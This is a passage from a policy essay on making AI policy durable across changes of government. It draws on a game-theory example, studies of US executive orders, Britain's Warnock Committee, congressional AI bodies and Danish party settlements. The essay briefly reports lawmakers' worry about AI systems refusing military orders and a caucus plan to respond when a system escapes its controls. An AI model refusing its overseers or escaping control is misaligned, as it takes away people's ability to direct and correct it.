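Suppose that each term of unrestricted building has a 20 percent chance of producing a capability that no later government can undo, which would fix policy at 0 permanently. Suppose also that the odds are even, δ is 0.9, and the halfway compromise prevents the capability from being built. If the compromise holds, each party loses 2.5 over all future terms. If the party that favours pursuit breaks it now, that party loses only about 1.9, because it might lock in its preferred policy, while the party that favours restriction loses about 8.1. The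 restricting party would lose about 6.6 if it broke the deal itself while governing. If nothing were irreversible, either party would lose 4.5 by breaking the deal.

With these numbers, the pursuing party breaks the compromise once the chance of irreversible success exceeds about 13 percent per term. The restricting party has the most to lose if the compromise collapses, but it cannot save it by complying with it. If it expects its rival to break the compromise at the first opportunity, it does better to impose a complete halt while it still governs.

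Supporters of pursuit can object that delay also does permanent harm. People may die before a treatment arrives, and a country that pauses may never regain a lead lost to a rival state. If those losses are large, a term of strict restriction is also partly irreversible, and the asymmetry shrinks or even reverses. Not every capability is permanent, either. A government could order a company to delete a model that nobody else has copied, but it could not recall a published one. How strong the asymmetry is therefore depends on the measure, and the parties are likely to disagree about that too.

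### What the example leaves out

The example fixes the chance of re-election, but a party may lose votes if it breaks a popular agreement, which would make the agreement easier to sustain. Members of the same party can also have different values of δ. A prime minister close to retirement may care little about the next parliament, while younger members expect to spend it in opposition. The parties' ideals may also change when they take office, which would fit the gap Chueri and Törnberg found between governing and opposition parties.

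The parties also have to agree on what counts as breaking the deal. In the example, everyone can see how strict the restrictions are, but in practice a minister can leave a law on AI audits untouched and cut the number of auditors. The opposition might notice only years later, or might mistake an ordinary budget cut for betrayal. A written agreement, such as the energy pact that Swedish parties signed in 2016, can reduce such disputes by stating what each side has promised.

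Even when the parties are patient enough to sustain a compromise (δ is high enough), they may not reach one. If each expects the other to impose its ideal policy regardless, neither has any reason to hold back, and both expectations prove correct. To compromise, the parties also have to find a bargain and trust each other to keep it.

Ortner's *Legislative Bargaining with Changing Political Power* models two parties whose policies affect their future political strength. They always compromise if the next election is far enough away, but an approaching election can cause long periods of gridlock, even though immediate agreement would be efficient. Bowen, Hwang and Krasa's *Agenda-Setter Power Dynamics* finds that uncertainty about power can encourage compromise. In its model, the politician who sets the agenda and the other politicians compromise when they believe the agenda-setter's power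 is neither very high nor very low. Difficult issues can lead to more compromise because the players would rather not find out how strong the agenda-setter is.

Dixit and colleagues find that supermajority requirements, which are meant to restrain the party in power, can lead to less compromise. A variation on the worked example suggests how this might happen. Suppose a rule allows each winner to move policy only to within a quarter of the scale of its own ideal, so that policy alternates between 1/4 and 3/4. At even odds, this reduces each party's average loss per term without a deal from 0.5 to about 0.31. The parties then have less to fear from each other, so the δ needed to sustain the halfway deal rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The 60-vote practice in the US Senate could similarly limit swings in AI law while giving the parties less reason to agree voluntarily.

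Finally, the example assumes that the electorate and interest groups stay the same, though a policy can create its own supporters. In the formal model in *Persistent unilateral action*, a president who acts alone on behalf of a weak group can start a process that gradually softens opposition, so the policy outlasts the president without any bargain between parties.

### How long executive orders last

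Nobody has a good count of how many bargains between parties were kept or broken. Political scientists have instead measured how long policies last. This tests the theory only indirectly, since a policy can survive for reasons unrelated to a bargain.

American executive orders most closely match the part of the example in which each winner does as it likes. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal officials on how to carry out the law. A later president can revoke it with another order, as Trump did with Biden's AI order in 2025. Other presidential directives are just as easy to reverse. The best-known example is the "Mexico City" policy, which denies American aid to foreign organisations that provide abortions. Reagan introduced it, Clinton reversed it, George W. Bush restored it, Obama reversed it again, Trump expanded it and Biden ended it.

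*Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) examined nearly 6,500 executive orders issued between 1937 and January 2021 and found that presidents had never formally revoked about three-quarters of them. It builds on *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower, 2017), which applied survival analysis to orders from 1937 to 2013 to estimate the risk that a president will revoke an order in a given year if it has lasted until then. Thrower found that this risk depended on political disagreement, both when the order was issued and later. Orders that presidents issued while in conflict with Congress lasted longer, which she attributes in *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* to their higher quality and the broader consensus behind them.

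Lowande and Poznansky checked her data and found that it had missed 20 revocations and credited 65 to the wrong president. Her main results broadly held after they corrected these errors. But in the supplement to *Executive Action that Lasts*, they report that when they also removed some control variables, such as inflation and the president's approval rating, the effects of divided government and of a change of party could switch from positive to negative or disappear. The most robust result concerned disagreement between the president who issued an order and the one who inherited it.

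Part of the difficulty is that presidents can revoke many executive orders at once. In 1986 Reagan signed a single order that revoked more than 360 earlier ones, about 23 percent of all the revocations in Thrower's data. The White House described them as obsolete or inactive. Counting each revocation as a separate political decision would make this routine cleanup look like hundreds of policy reversals.

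Lowande and Poznansky therefore asked the simpler question of whether an order was revoked during the next full presidential term. The average probability of revocation was 11 percent. It was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the original president's party had also controlled Congress when he signed the order. Both results fit the repeated-game account, in which policies imposed by one side are most likely to be reversed when power changes hands. But most orders survived the term even under a president from the other party.

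A simpler count found that a change of party had almost no effect. Pfiffner and Lee, in Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* (2017), reported that presidents since Truman had reversed only 508 of their predecessors' 4,244 orders. They put the average at 7.8 reversals a year after a change of party and 7.1 after a change of president within the same party. (They print these two figures as percentages, but their other averages are orders per year.) Their method explains much of the contrast with Lowande and Poznansky. A new president inherits orders from both parties, some of them decades old, and revoking one of those counts the same as revoking an order the defeated party signed last year.

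Presidents also revoke many orders for reasons unrelated to party rivalry. Lowande and Poznansky found that most revoked orders had been issued by a president of the same party as the one who revoked them. In about 29 percent of cases, presidents revoked their own orders. The total number of revocations is therefore a weak measure of party conflict.

A new president may keep an order without accepting it, because reversing it would provoke a fight. *Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript that follows up Thrower's article, covers amendments as well as revocations between 1955 and 2013. It finds that presidents altered fewer orders when they faced a hostile or cohesive Congress and strong public disapproval, especially if the change would have been large. An order kept to avoid a fight may not survive once Congress changes hands or the president becomes more popular.

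A count of revocations also misses amendments. Presidents later altered half of all executive orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31 percent, amended 21 percent and superseded 9 percent, with some orders in more than one group. If a new president narrowed an AI order but left it in force, a study of revocations alone would count it as surviving.

### Orders that later presidents could not undo

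Lowande and Poznansky also tested whether irreversible policies last longer. They distinguish between a policy, which a president can revoke, and its outcome, which may remain. They classified an order as having outcomes that are hard to reverse if it did at least one of these things:

- released property, people or information that the government could not recover
- physically moved or altered property
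- assigned property or personnel to a specific purpose

About 41 percent of orders qualified. Text searches of titles classified 63 percent of all the orders, and the two researchers coded the rest without seeing the date or the president's name. In a trial on 200 orders, they agreed with each other 89 percent of the time.

Presidents had revoked 21 percent of the orders classified as having irreversible outcomes, compared with 30 percent of the others. After Lowande and Poznansky adjusted for political conditions, a gap of 6.6 percentage points remained in the next presidential term. Changes of party appeared to matter mainly for orders with reversible outcomes, though this difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The classification is based on what an order told officials to do, not on whether they did it or whether anyone could have undone the result.

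Their three case studies show how irreversible actions constrain a successor. In 2015, after images of heavily armed police in Ferguson, Missouri, had caused public alarm, Obama recalled tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers and bayonets that the federal government had lent to local police. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then officials had scrapped or destroyed much of the equipment. In Michigan, the National Guard blew up the armoured vehicles in target practice. The value of controlled military equipment held by police fell from $1.17 billion at the end of Obama's presidency to $1.13 billion at the end of 2018, so the revocation had not led to a general increase.

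Obama himself ran into the same problem at Guantanamo Bay. On his second day in office he ordered the prison, which still held about 240 detainees, to be closed within a year. But the Bush administration had gathered little evidence that would stand up in court, and harsh interrogation had tainted some of what it had. Other countries were reluctant to take the detainees. These obstacles, along with political opposition at home, kept Obama from ever closing the prison. Trump's 2018 move of the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem was physically easier to reverse, but moving it back would have meant telling Israel that the United States no longer recognized Jerusalem as its capital. As a candidate, Joe Biden said, "I wouldn't reverse it. I wouldn't have done it in the first place."

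The police equipment case shows that restrictions are not always easier to reverse than building. Obama's order lasted because officials destroyed the equipment it restricted. A government that ordered AI companies to scrap specialised chips would make its policy similarly hard for a successor to reverse, while one that only required a licence to use them would not. On the building side, publishing a powerful model resembles the release of classified documents, another of Lowande and Poznansky's examples. A later president can classify the documents again, but people will still know what was in them.

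A party that wants its AI policy to last can therefore make changes that its rivals cannot reverse, instead of bargaining. That may protect the policy better than a promise, but it also gives the other party a reason to act first. Presidents have had fewer chances to make such changes over time. Until the early 1950s, a majority of executive orders had outcomes that were hard to reverse, compared with about one in five since Reagan's presidency. Lowande and Poznansky suggest that presidents have used up many of the opportunities, such as disposing of public land, and note that presidents often need Congress to supply the assets.

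### Laws, programmes and foreign policy

The evidence on laws suggests the opposite of Thrower's finding about executive orders. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied whether later Congresses amended significant American laws. Laws made by diverse coalitions, under divided government or with the House and Senate ideologically far apart, were less durable than laws made by strong, unified coalitions. They argue that this is because a unified majority can entrench what it wants against future change.

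Maltzman and Shipan count a law as changed whether a later Congress weakens or strengthens it. Their finding may therefore not be bad news for cross-party laws on AI, even though a coalition of both parties is diverse almost by definition. If both parties agreed on a modest audit requirement and extended it three years later, the original law would count as changed although the consensus behind it had grown. Their measure tracks whether the original wording of a bargain survives, and later amendments can change that wording without undoing the law's substance.

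The coalitions behind orders and laws also differ. A president who signs an order during a conflict with Congress tends to moderate it to avoid retaliation, but does not have to write Congress's demands into the text. A divided Congress has to build a majority clause by clause, often by leaving the hardest questions vague or postponing them. The resulting laws may need amending sooner, even if nobody wants to repeal them. This explanation would reconcile the two findings, but neither study tests it directly.

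Policies can also end when Congress abolishes the programme that carries them out. In *After Enactment* (2010), Berry, Burden and Howell also found that a federal programme's survival depends on later party coalitions, so it is risky to assume that an existing programme will continue. Lowande and Poznansky point out that the practical difficulties of ending a policy get little attention in such studies. For an AI testing institute, those difficulties would include dismissing specialists and ending agreements with companies, and they could lead a government to keep the institute open even if it would never have founded it.

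Agencies take a long time to write regulations, which leaves them open to reversal by the next administration. Penava (2021) summarises work by the legal scholars Bethany Davis Noll and Richard Revesz, who argue that new American administrations have learned to combine several tools for rolling back recent rules. In their view, any regulation from the last two years of a presidency is vulnerable, so a president has only about two years to make rules that last. An administration that wanted durable regulation of frontier AI would have to start early, when it might know least about the technology.

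A separate study, *Credibility and Policy Convergence* by Lee, Moretti and Butler, tested whether electoral competition makes politicians compromise. It compared House districts that a party had narrowly won with districts it had narrowly lost. Which party wins such a close race is largely chance, but the winner gains an advantage in the next election. If politicians adjusted to electoral strength, a party's narrow win should have changed how members from either party voted after the next election. The published version, *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (2004), reports that it made almost no difference. Voters chose between two positions but did little to bring them closer. The study covers individual members, who cannot make or enforce a bargain for their party, so it doesn't show whether leaders can. But it suggests that leaders who want a compromise on AI cannot expect close elections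 to produce one.

Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015), in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*, studied how countries' votes in the United Nations changed when a new leader took over. Votes moved more when the new leader depended on different social groups from the old one, especially in countries that were not democracies. Democratic institutions seem to limit how far a new leader can depart from existing policy, even without an explicit agreement between the parties. But a United Nations vote usually has little effect on a government at home. A rule on frontier AI would affect powerful companies and possibly a country's military position, so an incoming government would have much stronger reasons to change it.

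## Commissions, task forces and expert briefings

Even when two parties would both gain from a compromise, their leaders find it hard to work out the terms in public. A leader who proposes a compromise shows the other side how much the party might concede, and risks a revolt by its own supporters. Governments therefore sometimes give the task to a commission, a small appointed group that takes evidence for a year or two and then recommends a policy.

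Whoever appoints a commission's members influences the result. Party leaders can fill the seats in equal numbers, or a minister can choose people who hold no party office. The commission's instructions then narrow the question, ideally to one that people with opposed principles can answer. Members look for a position each can accept for their own reasons, and afterwards they defend it to colleagues who would distrust the same proposal from a rival. In Britain, party leaders can also allow a free vote, in which members of Parliament vote as they like without party instructions, so the leader of a divided party doesn't have to choose a side.

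### The Warnock Committee

British law on embryo research grew out of a government inquiry. Louise Brown, the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in 1978. IVF created human embryos outside the body, and no statute governed what doctors and scientists did with them. In 1982 Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government appointed an inquiry of 16 people, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, with members from medicine, science, law, social work and theology.

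The committee faced moral disagreements that evidence could not resolve. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* describes three positions. Some people held that an embryo has the same moral status as any other human being, so research that destroys it is wrong in principle. Others saw a collection of cells that needed no special protection. Gradualists took a middle view, that an embryo acquires moral status as it develops. The committee took evidence from about 300 expert individuals and organisations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public. But according to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, it never published this evidence or explained how it had used it, so outsiders could not tell whose arguments had influenced its conclusions.

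The committee declined to say when a person's life begins, a question it considered a mixture of fact and moral judgement, as *The beginning of becoming a human* recounts. It instead asked the practical question of how far into development it could be justifiable to destroy an embryo, and settled on 14 days after fertilisation.

An American government ethics board had proposed the same limit in 1979. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* explains that a structure called the primitive streak forms around day 15, after which the embryo can no longer split into twins. People concerned with individuality could accept a 14-day limit because an embryo that might still split is not yet a single individual, and those concerned with suffering could accept it because the nervous system had not begun to develop. The embryologist Anne McLaren, a member of the committee,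 strongly influenced the scientific case for the limit.

Warnock wanted a fixed number of days for political reasons. Biology alone did not require one, since embryos develop at slightly different speeds. In the Progress Educational Trust's *Baroness Mary Warnock interview on the 14 day rule*, she called the cut-off "the only reason it managed to get through Parliament". With a fixed limit, an inspector can count days, and a scientist who goes past it cannot argue that the embryo was still morally unimportant. The limit also barely restricted researchers, because they could not keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for anything like 14 days.

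The Warnock Committee's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) includes three formal dissents. Two members wanted a more permissive policy on surrogacy, three opposed all research on embryos, and four opposed creating embryos for research. A vaguer recommendation would probably have won more signatures, but it would have given Parliament nothing definite to vote on.

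### From a vote for a ban to the 1990 Act

The report did not persuade Parliament at first. Hansard (1984), the official record of debates, includes a petition from 2,962 residents of one constituency who wanted Parliament to forbid research on embryos. When MPs debated the report that November, the opening speaker hoped for "as much agreement as possible" and said he had come mainly to listen (Hansard, 1984).

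Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP, then introduced a bill that would have let doctors create an embryo only to help a particular woman have a child. In February 1985 the Commons backed it by 238 votes to 66. It failed because opponents used up the limited time for bills the government had not sponsored.

Over the next five years, medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing scheme that followed Warnock's recommendations, and scientists and patients founded Progress, a group that campaigned for research and was the forerunner of the trust that later interviewed Warnock. She entered the House of Lords in 1985 and argued for the limit there. In 1987 the government published plans for a law with two alternative clauses, one banning embryo research and one permitting it under licence, and promised a free vote. In April 1990 MPs voted to permit research by 364 to 193.

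Much of this apparent change of opinion came from higher turnout. Only 304 MPs voted on Powell's bill, on a Friday, when many are in their constituencies, while 557 voted in 1990. Support for a ban fell by just 45 votes, and a general election had taken place between the two votes. Days before the 1990 vote, British doctors had also announced the first pregnancies after testing embryos for inherited disease, which gave MPs a concrete benefit to weigh. The committee gave supporters a specific proposal that they could defend for six years, but it is less clear that its arguments changed many minds.

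The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to keep a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. It also created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses clinics and research projects. The Act bars doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the Authority. Parliament could therefore set the 14-day limit itself and leave decisions about individual experiments to a body that neither scientists nor politicians ran.

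### What later governments kept and widened

Successive governments kept the 14-day limit while allowing more kinds of research and treatment within it:

| Commons vote | Party in government | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1985 | Conservative | Powell's ban on embryo research | 238 for, 66 against; ran out of time |
| April 1990 | Conservative | Permit licensed research up to 14 days | 364 for, 193 against |
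| December 2000 | Labour | Permit research into serious diseases, including work on stem cells | 366 for, 174 against |
| May 2008 | Labour | Ban embryos that combine human and animal material | 176 for, 336 against |
| February 2015 | Conservative and Liberal Democrat coalition | Permit mitochondrial donation | 382 for, 128 against |

The 2000 vote approved regulations that took effect in 2001. Mitochondrial donation uses a donor's egg to prevent a mother from passing on certain inherited diseases, so the child has a small amount of the donor's DNA. Ministers used further expert reviews to prepare for both decisions, much as their predecessors had used Warnock's.

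The free vote still mattered in 2008. Gordon Brown at first expected Labour MPs to support the whole of that year's bill, but he allowed free votes on its most disputed parts after several Catholic ministers objected. No ministers resigned, and he still won the votes.

A better test of durability came after the 2010 election, when the new coalition planned to abolish the regulator to reduce the number of public bodies. It consulted on the plan, met broad opposition and decided in 2013 to keep the regulator. Ministers had the votes for abolition, so they kept it by choice rather than through neglect. The law Warnock recommended was still in force, in amended form, when Cave reviewed it in 2022.

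The limit now prevents research that scientists could otherwise do. In 2016 researchers kept embryos alive for 13 days and stopped because of the rule. An international society of stem cell scientists removed research beyond 14 days from its list of absolute prohibitions in 2021, and in late 2024 the British regulator proposed a limit of 28 days, which would require a new law. Supporters of the change want to study a stage at which many miscarriages and birth defects may originate. Warnock, who died in 2019, thought it too soon to extend a limit that scientists had only just reached. In Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14 day rule*, she pointed out that the public had needed six years to get from her report to the Act.

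If Parliament moves the limit as soon as it becomes inconvenient, opponents of research will have reason to think that the original promise was empty. Keeping the limit would mean forgoing knowledge that nobody could have obtained in 1984. Scientists can also now grow embryo-like structures from stem cells without fertilisation, and a rule that counts days from fertilisation fits these poorly.

A line for frontier AI would face these difficulties from the start. Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote that Congress should consider banning recursive self-improvement. But there is no simple measure of when a company's use of AI in its own research becomes recursive self-improvement. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that frontier models already write some of their own code. A ban would therefore stop work that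 companies are already doing, whereas the 14-day limit stopped no work at first. A draft by Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, would instead require companies to disclose such work and submit to audits, according to Lau and colleagues.

### Three American bodies

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the annual defence bill of 2018. Senior Republicans and Democrats on six committees chose 12 of its 15 members, and the Trump administration chose the other three. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Congress limited its mandate largely to national security and keeping the United States ahead in AI, so the commission could avoid most of the dispute over domestic regulation.

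The commission reported in March 2021, weeks after Joe Biden became president. It supplied draft legal text with its recommendations, and members of the armed services committees put some of the recommendations into annual defence bills. It also called for public money for American chip factories, which Congress approved in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, though a chip shortage and industry lobbying also pushed Congress towards the subsidies. Biden's administration introduced the tighter controls the commission wanted on exports of chipmaking equipment in October 2022. Congress did not create the academy the commission proposed for training government technologists, or raise research spending to the level it wanted.

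In late 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's majority leader, organised nine meetings called AI Insight Forums with his fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Technology executives, researchers, labour leaders and civil rights advocates attended the meetings, which were closed to the public. All 100 senators were invited to the first one. Schumer hoped to pass bipartisan legislation within a year, according to AP's *Tech titans give senators advice on AI in a closed-door forum*.

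The four senators published a roadmap in May 2024. Its most specific request was for at least $32 billion in AI spending. IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026) describes this as an annual figure, while WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* describes it as a total over three years. The annual figure is more likely, because the senators took the number from Schmidt's commission, which had proposed it as yearly spending. On rules for companies, the roadmap mostly asked committees to consider legislation. No general AI law followed, and Schumer lost control of the Senate's agenda when Republicans took the majority in January 2025.

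House leaders of both parties appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats in 2024. Its 253-page report that December contained 85 recommendations. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, told NOTUS that all 24 members had co-sponsored them and that the work had been "a really fun experience". In 2025 the House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by 409 votes to 2. The act covers one problem the task force discussed, but senators had introduced the bill months before the report appeared.

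The task force also avoided a central dispute, whether federal AI law should preempt (override) state laws, by recommending a study. House Republicans tried in 2025 to block most state AI rules for ten years, and the Senate rejected the idea almost unanimously. The draft that Trahan wrote with the task force's Republican chair, Jay Obernolte, included a three-year preemption of state laws on how companies build models. Trahan has since rewritten their bill on frontier models so that it would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without him.

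### Delay and vagueness

Critics say that such bodies let politicians look busy while they postpone a decision. The record of these bodies in Congress partly supports this criticism. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* said in September 2026 that earlier working groups on AI had produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps. In an Associated Press report republished by WFTV, Hickenlooper conceded that there was "a perception that we haven't done anything".

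But delay can help a compromise. If Thatcher's government had asked MPs to decide in early 1985, they might well have banned embryo research. The extra years helped because the proposal stayed the same and the technology moved slowly enough for Parliament to catch up. The executives and researchers who briefed senators in 2023 discussed much weaker systems than those of 2026, so Congress would have to redo part of that work even if it wanted to act on the roadmap.

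The criticism of vagueness applies more to the House task force than to the Warnock Committee. Requiring all 24 members to sign gives each a veto, which pushes the group towards studies, principles and spending. The Warnock Committee let seven members dissent on embryo research and kept a definite limit. Schmidt's commission was also specific, but mostly about spending and competing with China, which both parties already favoured. None of the three American bodies got the parties to agree on a binding restriction that one of them had previously opposed.

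Congress also lacked anyone willing and able to bring the recommendations to a vote. The British government wrote the 1990 bill and gave it parliamentary time. In the United States, the leaders who appointed the House task force had no duty to act on its report, and Speaker Mike Johnson refused to reconvene the task force, according to MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts*. The task force had looked for common ground between the parties, but in December 2025 House Democrats set up their own commission. An article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, linked the commission to the party's wish for a fuller AI platform.

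Electoral timing made leaders even less willing to compromise. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that in June 2026 many Democrats preferred to wait until after the November elections, when they could claim more of the credit for a law. A commission can show a party in that position what a compromise would look like, but it cannot remove the party's electoral incentive to wait.

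### Whether briefings change minds

Supporters of private briefings and crisis exercises hope that politicians will agree more readily once they have seen the danger for themselves. In May 2023 the Congressional AI Caucus helped host OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for about 60 lawmakers from both parties, according to Axios' *Democratic AI staffers to watch* (2023). Such attendance figures measure members' interest but not their views before or after the event.

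At a House roundtable with executives and academics in April 2026, members of both parties sounded alarmed. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Others worried about pornographic deepfakes or AI systems that refuse military orders. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) records their remarks, which may reflect views they held before the roundtable.

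The members' later conduct suggests that the roundtable had little effect on them. Dave Min's warning of a revolution came from this meeting, but within about two months his office gave NOTUS a much more balanced statement. Of the eight members AP named, only Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, was among the founders of the House's AI safety caucus that November. Joining a caucus is a crude measure of concern, but a member whom the roundtable had persuaded could easily have joined.

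In September 2026, a departing Anthropic researcher's public warning prompted a burst of proposals from both parties. Policy adviser Sam Silverman told the Hindustan Times that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 forums, but a viral warning, unlike a closed meeting, also reaches voters, which gives politicians more reason to respond.

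Crisis exercises are no easier to assess. The House select committee on China war-gamed an invasion of Taiwan in April 2023 and the next month adopted ten recommendations on defending the island. But its members had joined a committee devoted to competition with China, and many would have supported such measures without the game. To measure the effect of a classified AI briefing, researchers would need to record legislators' positions beforehand and compare those who attended with similar colleagues who did not.

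### The caucus of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, Democratic Representatives George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran announced the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which they lead. According to Smalley (2026) in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, eight of the 29 founding members are Republicans, including Moran. Three of the eight represent Utah.

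The caucus plans to endorse existing bipartisan bills and help write new ones. It also wants to respond quickly to AI incidents. When a system malfunctions or escapes its controls, the caucus would bring developers, independent experts and officials together to brief members and staff, and then identify possible policy responses, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026). Lau and colleagues add that the caucus would draw on members' contacts in industry and the intelligence community to assess what caused an incident. This could give both parties the same account of an accident before either settled on its own. But a caucus cannot issue subpoenas, so it depends on companies being willing to discuss their own failures.

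Its members favour different policies. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants to ban superintelligence, while Whitesides presents the caucus as an alternative both to banning AI and to doing nothing. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has said he would support a moratorium on state AI laws if it had exceptions for harms such as those to children. Many of the members had worked together before. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reported that in September ten representatives, three of them Republicans, urged House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. Six of the ten are now in the caucus. The new group gives existing allies a staffed meeting place, but it has not yet shown that it can recruit sceptics or persuade party leaders.

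### A select committee or a joint one

Several Democratic senators want a more permanent body. Ruben Gallego of Arizona and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico each asked in September for a bipartisan Senate select committee, a special panel for one subject. Luján argued that caucuses and task forces had helped members learn but could not provide sustained oversight (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). The handling of the Obernolte–Trahan draft supports his argument. Saxena reports that as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it into 11 bills.

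In November, Hickenlooper repeated the request in letters to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, the two candidates to lead Senate Democrats. He argued that the panel would help make Democrats "the party Americans trust" on AI. Republicans would have little reason to join a committee with that purpose. Van Hollen preferred a joint House-Senate committee that would leave lawmaking to existing committees.

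The opposition comes mainly from lawmakers who already have authority over AI. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from committees like his "makes no sense", though he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk. Ron Wyden, due to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see details first. In October, Hakeem Jeffries had not ruled out a select panel in the House, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming Democratic chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own committees.

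A new committee would also leave House and Senate leaders in control of which bills reach a vote. Van Hollen endorsed a rule change to address this, proposed by Democrat Jeff Merkley and Republican Steve Daines. Under one version, some bipartisan bills that had cleared committee would get a quick vote in the full Senate and need a two-thirds majority to pass. That is more than the 60 votes needed to end debate, but sponsors would no longer have to wait for a leader to schedule the bill. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer over Van Hollen on December 1, and Schumer has not said whether he supports a joint committee.

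## Party agreements and laws designed to outlast a government

A commission can find terms that rival parties accept, but it cannot stop the next government from discarding them. Parties that want more certainty have used written pacts, framework laws that set a long-term target and create an independent adviser, and riders (clauses attached to spending bills and often renewed every year). A later majority can undo any of these, but they differ in who has to agree at the start and how much trouble a new government faces if it abandons them.

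| Device | Who agrees | How a successor gets out | What getting out costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish *forlig* | Party leaderships | Gives notice before an election and is free after it | Little with proper notice, lost trust without it |
| Sweden's energy pact of 2016 | Five party leaderships | Walks out, since the text has no exit rule | Criticism from former partners |
| Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 | Parliament | Passes a repeal bill | Parliamentary time and an open vote |
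| US rider on embryo editing | Both houses of Congress and the president, every year | Leaves the clause out of the next spending bill | A fight over a bill that has to pass |

### The Danish forlig

Danish governments usually lack a majority in parliament, so ministers need opposition votes to pass laws. They often secure those votes through a forlig, or settlement. *Etableringen af politiske forlig som parlamentarisk praksis* (Pedersen 2011) defines a forlig as an informally binding coalition whose members promise to vote for an agreed law or package of laws. Each member can also veto later changes. Neither the constitution nor parliament's rules of procedure mention these agreements, according to Christiansen's *Politiske forlig og deres påvirkning af det danske demokrati*.

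*Om normer for politiske forlig* (Rosenkilde 2016), a briefing for parliament's presiding officers, describes the unwritten rules of a forlig. Signatories must keep the agreement and share responsibility for it, without advertising who won the negotiations. They can change it only unanimously, so one signatory can block an amendment that every other party in parliament wants. A party that wants to leave an open-ended forlig must say so explicitly before an election, and Christiansen adds that its withdrawal takes effect only after that election. The same approach applies to Denmark's policy on the European Union, where a change that the signatories dispute has to wait until after an election, according to the Danish Parliament's *Danish EU policy*.

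By custom, a party that enters government takes on the agreements its coalition partners have already signed. But a forlig lapses if the parties that signed it lose their combined majority. Christiansen therefore considers broad agreements the most likely to last, since signatories from both left and right are likely to keep a majority whichever side wins. Of 105 agreements made between 2019 and 2021, excluding those on Covid-19, 83 included parties from both blocs.

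Christensen's *Forligsparlamentarismen, ministerstyret og centraladministrationen* uses Finance Ministry lists to count the agreements in force in different years. A list from January 2012 contained 67 agreements made between 2001 and 2010. By February 2021, after two changes of government between left and right, 30 from that decade were still listed. The rest did not necessarily fail, because some agreements expire and parties replace others with new ones. Christensen also warns that the line between a forlig and a looser deal is blurred.

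Rosenkilde writes that a party that breaks a forlig loses credibility, which rivals can expose to voters and which makes later negotiations harder. Christiansen cites a count of 115 agreements in force in February 2021. Danish parties are therefore playing many repeated games with the same opponents at once, and a party that broke one agreement would probably risk its influence over many others. Christiansen calls breaches extremely rare.

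Opposition parties gain influence over policy by giving up some of their freedom to attack the government. Christiansen and Seeberg (2016), in *Cooperation between Counterparts in Parliament from an Agenda-Setting Perspective*, describe this as a trade of criticism for policy and find that parties inside an agreement talk about its subject in public less than parties outside it. That probably protects the policy, but voters may hear fewer alternatives.

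Pedersen traces these Danish rules to the nineteenth century, when the king appointed conservative governments that had no majority in the lower house. Their opponents signed agreements to avoid something worse, and one opponent called an 1880 defence deal "poison for parliamentary life". A Social Democrat stated the veto explicitly in 1914. After the 1973 election doubled the number of parties, the established ones began writing the veto into agreements because they had no experience with the new parties and did not yet trust them.

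The rules were under most strain when a government no longer needed its partners. Nearly every party in parliament, but not the Conservatives, had signed a forlig on schools in 1993. In 2001 the Conservatives and the Liberals formed a government that had a majority with the support of the Danish People's Party. The next April, without the consent of the other signatories, the government proposed ending local councils' duty to offer pupils teaching in their mother tongue. The prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, denied that this was a breach, arguing that the government parties had announced before the election that they wanted changes. Under the established rule such an announcement was not enough, and Pedersen counts the episode as a breach.

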